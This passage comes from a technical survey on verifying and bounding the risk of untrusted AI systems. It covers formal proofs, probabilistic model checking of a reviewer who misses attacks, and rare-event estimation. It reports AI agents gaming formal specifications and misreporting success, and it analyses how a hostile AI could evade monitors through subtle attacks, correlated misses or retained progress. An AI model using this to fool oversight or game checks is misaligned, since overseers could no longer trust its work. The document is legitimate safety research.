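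An attacker with full knowledge of this safeguard broke the constraints in every episode when its actions ran directly, but never when the safeguard was in place. During the safeguarded attack, the solver had to choose every step, so the AI saved no time. With an ordinary language model on a power-plant scheduling problem, the system ran almost three times as fast as the solver alone, at 2.1 per cent higher cost. This approach needs an exact test for safety and a solver that always has a safe action. Both exist for batteries and power plants, but they would be hard to provide for an AI that writes software.

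A refusal can help a tool-using agent correct its request. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a verified program blocks a request because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. The agent asks the customer, and the corrected request goes through.

### When an AI writes the specification

Writing the two machines and their proof by hand takes a lot of expert work, so Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude models read the framework's code and write the specification and proof. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

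A verifier shows that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out that when one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, nothing checks the translation from ordinary language. In one of its examples, the model adds the desired conclusion as an assumption, and the resulting proof is valid.

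An AI that can see the code may also write a specification that just describes what the code does, bugs included. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested for this with 903 faulty C programs. They gave three language models each program and a description of what it should do, without revealing that the program was faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, but each model wrote a faithful one for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases, a faulty program passed verification. The specification had followed the faulty code in 111 of these and was too weak to expose the bug in the other 74. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they may be capable of better results.

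Moon and Varshney try to prevent this with an information barrier. The AI first writes the safety properties from a description of the framework's interface and a template. The pipeline locks these properties before the AI sees the code and builds the concrete machine. Hiding the code throughout would make specifications much less likely to pass verification. In Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs, 18 per cent of specifications passed when the models could see both the requirement and the code, but only 9 per cent passed when they saw the requirement and the function's signature (its inputs and output).

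The barrier is not complete. The interface description comes from an earlier phase in which an AI reads the code, so a mistake in the code could still influence the properties. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, so the model may have seen it during training.

Each specification then has to pass three gates:

1. **Resolution.** Dafny can read the specification and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
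2. **Vacuity.** Verification fails after the pipeline removes almost all the content of the proof. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand too little.
3. **Discrimination.** Verification fails after an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof.

Moon and Varshney found a fault that all three gates miss. The document agent should read only approved documents, but the template had fields only for file paths and tool calls, not for documents. When the researchers removed the barrier, the AI identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then trivially true, and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. With the barrier in place, the AI recorded document reads as tool calls, so the property applied to those reads. The gates alter only the proof file, so they do not test whether each safety property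 has anything to apply to. The researchers propose an extra check that each list covered by a safety property can be non-empty in some reachable state.

### Treating the proof writers as untrusted

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) assumes that an AI agent writing proofs may make mistakes or try to pass verification without doing the work. The agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, or hide a claim that the verifier accepts without proof.

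Philipp also distrusts the verifier's tools. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, turns a claim about a program into a logical formula and passes it to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the claim. Unlike a counterexample, which anyone can check, an "unsatisfiable" result leaves nothing to inspect. The result can also be wrong. Philipp found a satisfiable formula that z3 reports as unsatisfiable in its default configuration, although Verus does not produce formulas of that kind. Dafny relies on a solver in the same way.

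His remedy has four parts:

- A person reviews each specification, and the system then blocks the agents that work from it from changing it.
- The solver has to give a certificate, a list of small reasoning steps, which verified checkers test. Most certificate formats have two separately written checkers.
- A manifest lists everything that people still have to trust, including every claim without a proof.
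- A separate agent repeats all the tests from a clean start, because an agent's report on its own work does not count as evidence.

With this arrangement, AI agents built checkers that certified all 3,726 solver answers behind 20 Rust packages. The independent reviews were necessary, since one specification failed four of its six even though the agents' own validation tool reported full success every time.

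Philipp then tested the arrangement much as a control evaluation would, using planted defects instead of a red team's policy. None of the 44 defects aimed at the verified checkers and the translation step got through, but 14 of the 17 aimed at the ordinary software that enforces the rules did. After repairs, none of the 17 got through, but Philipp had designed the repairs for those defects. The enforcement software also still runs under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might succeed.

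A frozen specification can still be wrong. For example, one of Philipp's specifications requires a checker never to accept a false certificate, but a checker that also leaked its input would still meet that requirement. Only a person who reads the specification is likely to notice such an omission. In this project, people had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with about 132,000 lines of proofs and code that the agents wrote. AI agents helped with the reviews, but almost all of them used the same model as the agents that wrote the specifications, so they may have missed the same mistakes.

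## Worst-case probabilities from probabilistic model checking

In the reviewer example, a check on harmful work always leads to *caught*, but real reviewers sometimes miss things. If the analyst changes the table so that a check may also lead to *harm*, the strategy "always check" no longer guarantees safety under ATL, whether the reviewer misses one attempt in ten or one in a billion. Probabilistic model checking distinguishes these cases by computing the highest probability of harm that the AI can bring about.

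### Markov chains, MDPs and stochastic games

In a Markov chain, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), it also depends on the action that a player picks. A stochastic game has several players. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines such a game as a concurrent game structure in which the players' combined moves determine a probability for each possible next state.

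| Model | Who makes choices | What a model checker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | nobody | the probability of harm |
| MDP | the AI | the highest probability of harm over all the AI's policies |
| Stochastic game | the people and the AI | the lowest level at which the people can hold that maximum |

An MDP or a stochastic game becomes a Markov chain once every player follows a fixed strategy, because no choices remain. An MDP is a suitable model for an untrusted AI facing a safeguard with fixed rules. The transition probabilities account for those rules and the reviewer's error rate, so only the AI makes choices.

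### Formulas with a probability bound

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state a bound on the probability of an event. For example, the formula P≤0.1[F harm] means that the probability of harm ever occurring is at most 0.1. In an MDP, this bound must hold for every policy, so it applies whatever the AI does. The query Pmax=?[F harm] returns the maximum probability of harm over all policies.

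Probabilistic ATL (PATL) extends ATL to stochastic games. In PATL, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩^≥0.9 G safe means that the people have a strategy that keeps the system safe with probability at least 0.9 whatever the others do. Once the people have chosen a strategy, each response by the opponents produces a single run in ATL and a probability distribution over runs in PATL (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025, *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities*). A further logic, rPATL, adds rewards, which are numbers that accumulate during a run, so it can also express that people can finish a job with at most 20 checks on average. PRISM-games can check rPATL formulas.

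Players in PATL may choose at random, so the PATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩^≥0.5 G safe is true in the game with two routes, although the ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe is false.

These bounds apply to a whole run. Zhang and colleagues propose a logic that can instead bound each step, for example by stating that a group can always stay in a safe region for one more step with probability at least 0.9. PATL cannot express this property. The property gives only a weak guarantee over long runs, because a system that satisfies it might stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of only 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

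Chance can also determine what kind of opponent people face. In an arm-wrestling game by Ballot and colleagues, each player is left-handed or right-handed with a known probability, and some opponents give up when intimidated. One player's best plan is to try intimidation and then compete with the stronger hand. It can fail only against an opponent who has the same strong hand and does not give up, so it wins with probability at least

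1 − (0.8 × 0.75) − (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.37.

They suggest this approach for computer security, where defending against every possible attacker may be infeasible. Applying it to an untrusted AI would require estimating the probability that the AI has a given skill, and analysts rarely have good grounds for such an estimate. The calculations below therefore let the AI choose its actions freely and use probabilities only for how well the safeguard works.

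### Value iteration

The standard way to compute the maximum probability is value iteration. Let x_k(s) be the highest probability with which the AI can cause harm within k steps from state s. At the start, x₀ is 1 for *harm* and 0 for every other state. *Harm* keeps the value 1, and each round updates the other states:

x_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_k(s′).

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Like the deletion loop, this calculation works backwards one step at a time, but it gives each state a number instead of keeping or deleting it.

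Suppose the AI works for 100 steps and the reviewer checks every submission. Each check catches harmful work with probability 0.9, and being caught ends the run. The table gives the probability of each next state from *working*.

| AI's action in *working* | working | caught | harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit sound work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit harmful work | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first round, harmful work gives 0.1 and sound work gives 0, so x₁(working) = 0.1. In the second round, both give 0.1, because after sound work the AI can still attack in the remaining step. No later round changes the value, so the worst-case chance of harm over 100 steps is 0.1. Extra steps don't help the AI, because its first harmful submission ends the run whether or not the reviewer catches it.

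The maximum probability also covers policies that wait until a particular step to act, use memory or choose at random. A standard result on MDPs shows that neither memory nor randomness can raise the maximum as long as the policy's choices can depend on the current state and the number of steps left. By contrast, the sampling methods of D'Argenio and colleagues can miss the worst policy.

Without a step limit, the computed values rise towards the true maximum, and the program needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping when the values barely change can give a badly wrong result. Suppose that each step from a state leads to harm with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the system in that state. Harm is then certain in the long run, but the computed value rises by 0.001 in the first round and slightly less in the second. A program that stops when a change falls below 0.001 would report about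 0.002 instead of 1. More careful algorithms also compute an upper bound and stop only when the rising values are close to it.

When players in a stochastic game move simultaneously, each update requires solving a small table game like the two-route example, in which both sides may choose at random.

### The worst policy and a particular policy

The worst case depends heavily on what happens after the reviewer catches the AI. Suppose people restart it, and it gets ten attempts in all. With j attempts left, the highest chance of harm is

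y_j = 0.1 + 0.9 · y_{j−1}, where y₀ = 0,

because an attempt either succeeds at once or leaves the AI with one fewer. This works out to y_j = 1 − 0.9^j.

| Attempts allowed | Worst-case chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

The reviewer would have to catch 99 per cent of attempts to keep the ten-attempt figure down to 0.1. An organisation can also allow ten attempts without restarting anything, by running ten copies of the AI and shutting down only the copies the reviewer catches.

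One possible policy submits harmful work with probability one in a million at each step and sound work otherwise. Over 100 steps, it submits harmful work in about 1 run in 10,000. The reviewer misses a tenth of those submissions, so harm occurs in about 1 run in 100,000.

This rate is the answer to P=?[F harm] on the Markov chain that the policy produces, while 0.1 is the answer to Pmax=?[F harm] on the MDP. Both describe the same reviewer and the same 100 steps, but they differ by a factor of 10,000. The low rate predicts accidents as long as the AI goes on behaving as it has. It says almost nothing about the safeguard, since with no reviewer at all the same policy would cause harm in only 1 run in 10,000. A safety case for an untrusted AI needs the maximum, because it assumes that the AI may attack whenever it likes. (Estimating a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 from test runs is a separate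 difficulty.)

### Catch rates from experiments

A control evaluation is the obvious source for the 0.9. Suppose reviewers catch 180 of 200 harmful submissions by a red team. The 95 per cent interval for the true catch rate runs from about 0.85 to 0.94. This is narrower than the Chernoff bound's margin of almost 10 points either side for 200 runs, because the exact calculation accounts for the smaller variation in rates near 1.

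| Catch rate | Worst case, one attempt | Worst case, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

With ten times as many trials and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.89–0.91, and the probability for ten attempts would lie between about 0.60 and 0.70.

An interval MDP carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. It stores a range for each transition instead of a single probability, and value iteration takes the worst case over the AI's actions and over all the probabilities that the ranges allow. Suppose a harmful attempt can also fail unnoticed, which leaves the AI free to try again:

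| Outcome of a harmful attempt | Range | Worst allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| harm | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| unnoticed failure | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| caught | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 |

The algorithm first gives each outcome its minimum probability, which uses 0.88 of the total. It then assigns the remaining 0.12, starting with the worst outcome. *Harm* gets 0.09, which brings it to its maximum, and the unnoticed failure gets the other 0.03. If v is the worst-case chance of harm, then v = 0.15 + 0.05v, so v is about 0.16. The result also holds if the true probabilities change during the run, as long as they stay within their ranges.

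A model with many measured rates needs a wider interval for each rate. If 20 rates each have an independent 95 per cent interval, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true values is only about 36 per cent. Using 99.75 per cent intervals raises this to at least 95 per cent.

Intervals of this kind don't account for a change of attacker. Suppose half of the red team's 200 submissions were crude and half were subtle, and the reviewers caught 99 of the crude ones and 81 of the subtle ones. The average detection rate is still 0.9, but a hostile AI would submit only subtle work. The model should therefore list the two kinds as separate actions, so that value iteration selects the subtle one. The worst-case probability that at least one attempt gets past the reviewers then rises to 0.19 for one attempt and 0.88 for ten.

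### Misses that share a cause

The formula 1 − 0.9^j is correct only if each check has a 0.9 chance of catching an attack, regardless of how the earlier checks went. Reviewers who miss one attack may miss the next for the same reason. Depending on that reason, the true chance of harm may be higher or lower than the formula gives.

Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and the reviewer always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. A red team that picks kinds at random will see about 180 catches in 200 trials. An AI with ten attempts can try each kind once, so it is certain to succeed, but the formula gives a probability of 0.65. This requires the AI to remember which kinds it has tried. If every restart erases its memory and it picks a kind at random each time, 0.65 is correct.

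Suppose instead that the reviewer catches everything on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth, perhaps because of exhaustion. If the AI cannot tell which kind of day it is and makes all ten attempts on the same day, the chance of harm is only 0.1, because the reviewer would catch either every attempt or none.

A shared cause is especially dangerous when an organisation relies on several checks in a row. Two independent checks that each miss 1 in 10 attacks would together miss 1 in 100. If both miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 1 in 10. Without evidence about how the misses overlap, 1 in 10 is the only safe upper bound.

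Evaluators can gather that evidence by running both checks on the same submissions. If their misses were independent, both checks would be expected to miss about two of 200 harmful submissions. If they both miss the same 15, the analyst should use the joint miss rate in the model instead of multiplying the separate rates. The analyst can also add known shared causes to the state, such as whether the reviewer is exhausted. In an ordinary MDP, the AI can see this and wait until the reviewer is exhausted, which makes the result cautious.

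### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to agents built on language models. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, analyse a model that controls a small simulated task. The task is an MDP, and the language model acts as a memoryless policy in it. Their tool builds the resulting Markov chain as follows:

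1. Describe the current state in a prompt.
2. Turn the language model's answer into an action, or use a default action if the answer is not valid.
3. Add every state to which this action can lead, and repeat the process for each new one.
4. When no new states appear, pass the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the exact probability of the unwanted event.

The researchers fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. They tested five small open models, much weaker than today's best, against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the probability of failure.

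| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker on ice falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is another case of safety without usefulness. Its chain has only 4 states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so the policy can never reach it. A policy that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row would produce a chain of this size.

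These results are exact for one combination of model, seed, prompt and answer parser, and a new prompt could produce a different policy. They are also weak evidence about the worst case. Gemma 3 4B never runs out of fuel, but three other models always do, so the maximum probability of running out over all policies in the taxi task is 1. Value iteration on the MDP would compute that maximum without a language model. The largest chain in the experiments had 691 states, and most of the running time was waiting for the language models to answer.

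Often no MDP is available. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the agent's current state in results from the PRISM model checker to find the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

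In household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini reached an unsafe state 40.6 per cent of the time without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, this fell to 14.1 per cent, but completed tasks also fell, from 59.4 to 47.7 per cent. In driving simulations, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds in advance without false alarms. At a stricter threshold, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test run.

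The method has an error bound. Given enough runs, the computed probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the bound does not apply to their experiments. The bound also assumes that the recorded facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. An agent that acts on something it read an hour earlier could violate this assumption, and the bound does not include the resulting error.

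A learned chain describes how the agent behaved while the researchers were recording it. For the household agents, the method adds one imaginary observation to every transition the task's rules permit, so that unseen transitions do not get probability 0. If a state has three permitted successors and the agent left it 30 times without choosing the harmful one, the chain gives the harmful successor a probability of 1/33, or about 3 per cent. A hostile AI that behaved well during the recording could still choose that successor every time afterwards.

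Work of this kind is still rare. Dantas and colleagues write that no study in their corpus applies PRISM-style PCTL checking to agents' plans. This is hard to reconcile with their inclusion of *ProbGuard*, which uses PRISM to evaluate PCTL queries, although on a chain learned from past runs and not on a plan. Elsewhere they more carefully name *ProbGuard* as the only example of probabilistic model checking in the corpus and AgentGuard as one outside it. Their corpus also omits the study by Gross and colleagues. Both that study and *ProbGuard* analyse the behaviour of a given agent. To bound what a hostile agent could do, an analyst would have to list every action open to it, as in the reviewer's MDP, and measure how often the safeguard stops each one.

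## Estimating rare catastrophic actions from test runs

In the reviewer example, an AI that submits harmful work at one step in a million causes harm in about 1 run in 100,000. Evaluators who watch 1,000 of its runs have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no harm. A clean record still gives them an upper limit on the rate, and special sampling methods can estimate rates too low to observe directly. But all these results apply only to the policy the AI follows during the tests.

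### What a clean record shows

Suppose each run causes harm with the same probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without harm is then (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent, evaluators who have seen n clean runs can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p ≈ 3/n,

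because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean runs support a bound of 1 per cent, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. A single failure among those 3 million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

Rates this low matter when people use an AI on a very large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Something that happens in one response in a million would then happen about 2,500 times a day.

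Software engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, cite a 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to show that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the formula requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

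Estimating a rate takes even more runs than bounding it. Estimating a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10 per cent of that probability would take about 100 billion ordinary runs, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Evaluators can save most of these runs by testing an altered copy of the AI that fails often, and then correcting for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It suits language models because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an output y gives the probability of the whole output, both for the original model, p(y), and for the altered copy, q(y). If the copy produces N outputs, the estimated failure rate of the original is

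(1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over all the outputs that count as failures.

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the output's importance weight. Suppose the original takes a catastrophic action in one run in a million and the copy takes it in one run in ten. If the copy makes every form of the action 100,000 times as likely, each catastrophic output has a weight of 1/100,000. In 1,000 runs, the copy takes the action about 100 times. The weights of those outputs add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives about one in a million, the original's true rate.

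In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Their program uses the original model rather than training an altered copy. It repeatedly cuts a story at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual text. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities, it worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

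### Failures that the sampler misses

Importance sampling can go badly wrong because of under-coverage, which occurs when the altered copy makes some forms of a failure common and leaves others rare. Suppose the catastrophic action has two forms, A and B, and the original takes each in one run in 2 million. The altered copy takes form A in one run in ten but form B in only one run in a billion.

In 1,000 runs of the copy, evaluators will see about 100 cases of A and almost certainly none of B. Their estimate will be one in 2 million, half the true rate. If B does appear, that one run has a weight of 500 and raises the estimate to about 0.5. The estimate is correct on average only because a one-in-a-million chance of a huge overestimate balances a near-certain underestimate. If B made up 99 per cent of the real risk, the usual estimate would be too low by a factor of 100.

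The results don't show this. All the observed cases of A have the same weight, so the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that evaluators cannot use the weights they observe to confirm that the copy covers the failures they have not observed.

### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues try to limit under-coverage when training the altered copy. In each training step, the copy produces a batch of outputs, and the program adjusts the copy's parameters to raise a score that tends to go with the failure. The program also penalises changes that move the copy's next-token probabilities away from the original's. This penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven, which suggests that the copy has started to favour a few forms of the failure. The main experiments used 300 steps with 128 outputs each.

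The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in the output. This is not a harm, but it allows an accurate check because the true rate can be worked out from ordinary runs. The model assigns a probability to every token at every step, including tokens that are not sampled.

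The table gives results for GPT-2 Small with ten-token outputs. The target is for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column compares total compute, including that used to train the copy.

| Event | True rate | Ordinary runs needed | Runs of the altered copy needed | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three given tokens in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
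| Three given tokens in order | 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| Three given tokens in order | 1.2 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| One given token (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |

Training the altered copy takes far more compute than it saves when the event is fairly common. It saves a great deal for the rarest events, and most of that saving remains when outputs are longer. For 50-token outputs, the altered copy needed about 1,100 runs where ordinary sampling needed 92 million, and the total compute was still about 950 times lower.

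The accuracy target is loose, since an estimate of one in 100 million meets it when the true rate is one in 10 million. With only 128 runs per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Events that can happen in more ways were also harder to estimate. When three tokens could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold.

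For a real catastrophe, someone must find a suitable score to train on. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. The score could reward the delete command alone. The copy would then waste some runs on attempts without the permissions, but this would do little harm to the estimate. A score that left out another way to destroy the data would be worse, because the copy might rarely use that method and the penalty could not correct this.

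### Splitting runs that get closer to failure

Splitting leaves the AI unaltered and spends more effort on runs that have already come part of the way to a failure. It relies on the fact that a small probability can be a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage).

Suppose a failure requires an AI to pass six stages, each with probability 1/10, so the overall rate is one in a million. Evaluators start 1,000 runs, and about 100 pass the first stage. They make ten copies of each of these, run all 1,000 copies through the second stage, and repeat the process for each later stage. After 6,000 partial runs, they have seen about 100 failures, and multiplying the fractions that passed each stage gives an estimate of the overall rate. 6,000 complete runs would almost certainly have produced no failures.

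Liu and colleagues use a version called a weighted ensemble. At several points during generation, their program groups unfinished outputs by how close they seem to a failure. It then copies outputs in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 100 outputs seem close to a failure, the program might replace them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it very noisy.

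One of their tests measured how often a story-writing model with 33 million parameters produces a toxic continuation of a particular opening. Direct sampling with about a million runs put the rate at 1.24 in 100,000. Each weighted ensemble used 14,336 samples, and the results depended on the signal of progress:

| Signal used to group unfinished stories | Share of trials that found no toxic story | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
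|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 91% | 0.18× |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 6% | 0.38× |
| The model's internal state early on, toxicity score later | 3–9% | 1.0–2.2× |

Direct sampling with the same budget would find nothing about 84 per cent of the time. The best ensembles nearly always found something, but the standard deviation of their estimates between trials was larger than the estimate itself. Averages over 40 trials came within about 4 per cent of the reference rate, but that rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by more than a quarter.

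On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, average estimates for three kinds of harmful response were within 14 to 26 per cent of the reference. However, these responses occurred at rates between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, which direct sampling can also measure fairly easily.

Splitting did clearly better when the researchers later widened the definition of a failure by lowering the toxicity threshold, and reused the old samples. Its weighted ensembles gave estimates that were off by 1 to 14 per cent. Two methods that steer sampling towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because they had rarely sampled the newly included stories. Splitting could therefore be useful to evaluators who discover late that their definition of harm was too narrow.

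Splitting can also search a model's internal state instead of its text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice for the next token. The rates range from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and the models are transformers with one, two or four layers. For each set of activations, the numbers a network computes internally, the program measures how far the target token is from being the top choice. It discards the sets where the token is furthest from the top, copies the others and changes the copies by small random amounts.

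Earlier methods that search for suitable inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Another earlier method, which also works with activations, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that tended to overestimate did best. A safety case would probably use such a penalty, since an underestimate could lead an organisation to deploy a dangerous system.

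Parulekar and Liu say their method provides estimates and does not certify safety. The program samples from a fitted distribution that may not match the real activations, and it may find activations that no actual input would produce.

Splitting helps only if runs that will end in failure look different from other runs beforehand. The experiment with random groups shows what happens without a useful signal. If an AI worked normally until it attacked, and its internal state revealed nothing useful to the evaluators, there would be no basis for favoring some runs over others.

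### Testing a long task one milestone at a time

Many catastrophic actions would require several steps, and evaluators can test each step separately. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues divided dangerous tasks into milestones that an agent must pass in order. They prepared a starting state just before each milestone and ran the agent from there several times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it a clean sheet if the agent fails every time, and they calculate what that implies about a campaign of many attempts at the whole task.

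The answer depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. A task can also have checkpoints at some milestones, in which case a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint it reached.

The bound comes from counting the places where the necessary successes could fall. Take a task with k milestones and a budget of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. This winning streak can end at attempt k, k + 1, or any later attempt up to B, so there are B − k + 1 possible windows. The chance of success throughout any particular window is at most p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i. The chance that at least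 one window succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

P(completion) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

Under full retention, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts, which gives many more possibilities than full reset. If checkpoints divide the task into a segments, the number of possibilities is the binomial coefficient C(B − k + a, a). Full reset is the case a = 1, and full retention is the case a = k. The table applies this formula to 100 attempts at four milestones, each with a success chance of 0.001.

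| What a failure erases | Possible placements | Bound on the chance of completion |
|---|---|---|
| All progress (full reset) | 97 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 4,753 | about 5 in a billion |
| Nothing (full retention) | 3,921,225 | about 4 in a million |

By this measure, an agent with the same skill at every milestone is therefore about 40,000 times as dangerous if it can keep its progress after a failed attempt as it is under full reset. An organisation can move a deployment towards full reset by restoring the environment after each failed attempt, provided the AI cannot store its progress elsewhere.

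### What ten failures at each milestone certify

Evaluators do not know the success chances, so they have to infer limits on them from the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a record from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at all four milestones of one task. If the true success chances are p₁ to p₄, the probability of such a record is

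(1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10 × (1 − p₃)^10 × (1 − p₄)^10.

At 97.5 per cent confidence, evaluators can reject every combination of success chances that makes this probability smaller than 2.5 per cent. One milestone could still have a success chance of 31 per cent, but only if the others had none, in which case the agent would never finish. Among the remaining combinations, the agent is most likely to finish when every milestone has a success chance of 8.8 per cent, which gives it about a 6 in 100,000 chance of passing all four in a row.

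To keep the risk of completion below 1 per cent under full reset, there can be at most 166 windows, which allows a budget of 169 attempts. Counting windows slightly overestimates the risk, because an agent that passes one or more milestones and then fails has used up several attempts before it can start again. A computer-assisted proof that follows the process more closely raises the budget to 185 attempts, the maximum the same record can support. Under full retention, the record supports only 10 attempts.

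Larger budgets widen the gap. With a million attempts and a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. The number grows roughly with the fourth root of the budget under full reset and in proportion to the budget under full retention.

The theory also implies where to test. Suppose the agent has a million attempts, each milestone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a checkpoint separates one milestone from the other three. The agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone, which takes about a thousand attempts, but passing the other three in a row takes about a billion. Nearly all the tests should therefore go to the three-milestone segment, divided equally among its milestones.

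Evaluators have to fix the number of tests before they see any results. If the agent passes even one test, this procedure certifies nothing.

### A cause that lasts for the whole campaign

These guarantees hold only if the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Its chance of success at each milestone must also never exceed the tested chance, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and deployment the transport assumption, and they stress that the tests do not check it. It fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared starting states are harder than those the agent reaches by itself. They also mention a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

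The assumption holding on average is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a task with two milestones, full retention, and a budget of two attempts. Each campaign has a hidden variable that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, and stays fixed throughout. Every attempt succeeds if the variable is 1 and fails if it is 0.

Evaluators who test each milestone in fresh campaigns will measure a success rate of r for both. The chance of passing both milestones is also r, because an agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second, but the formula gives r². If r is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 1 in 1,000,000, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

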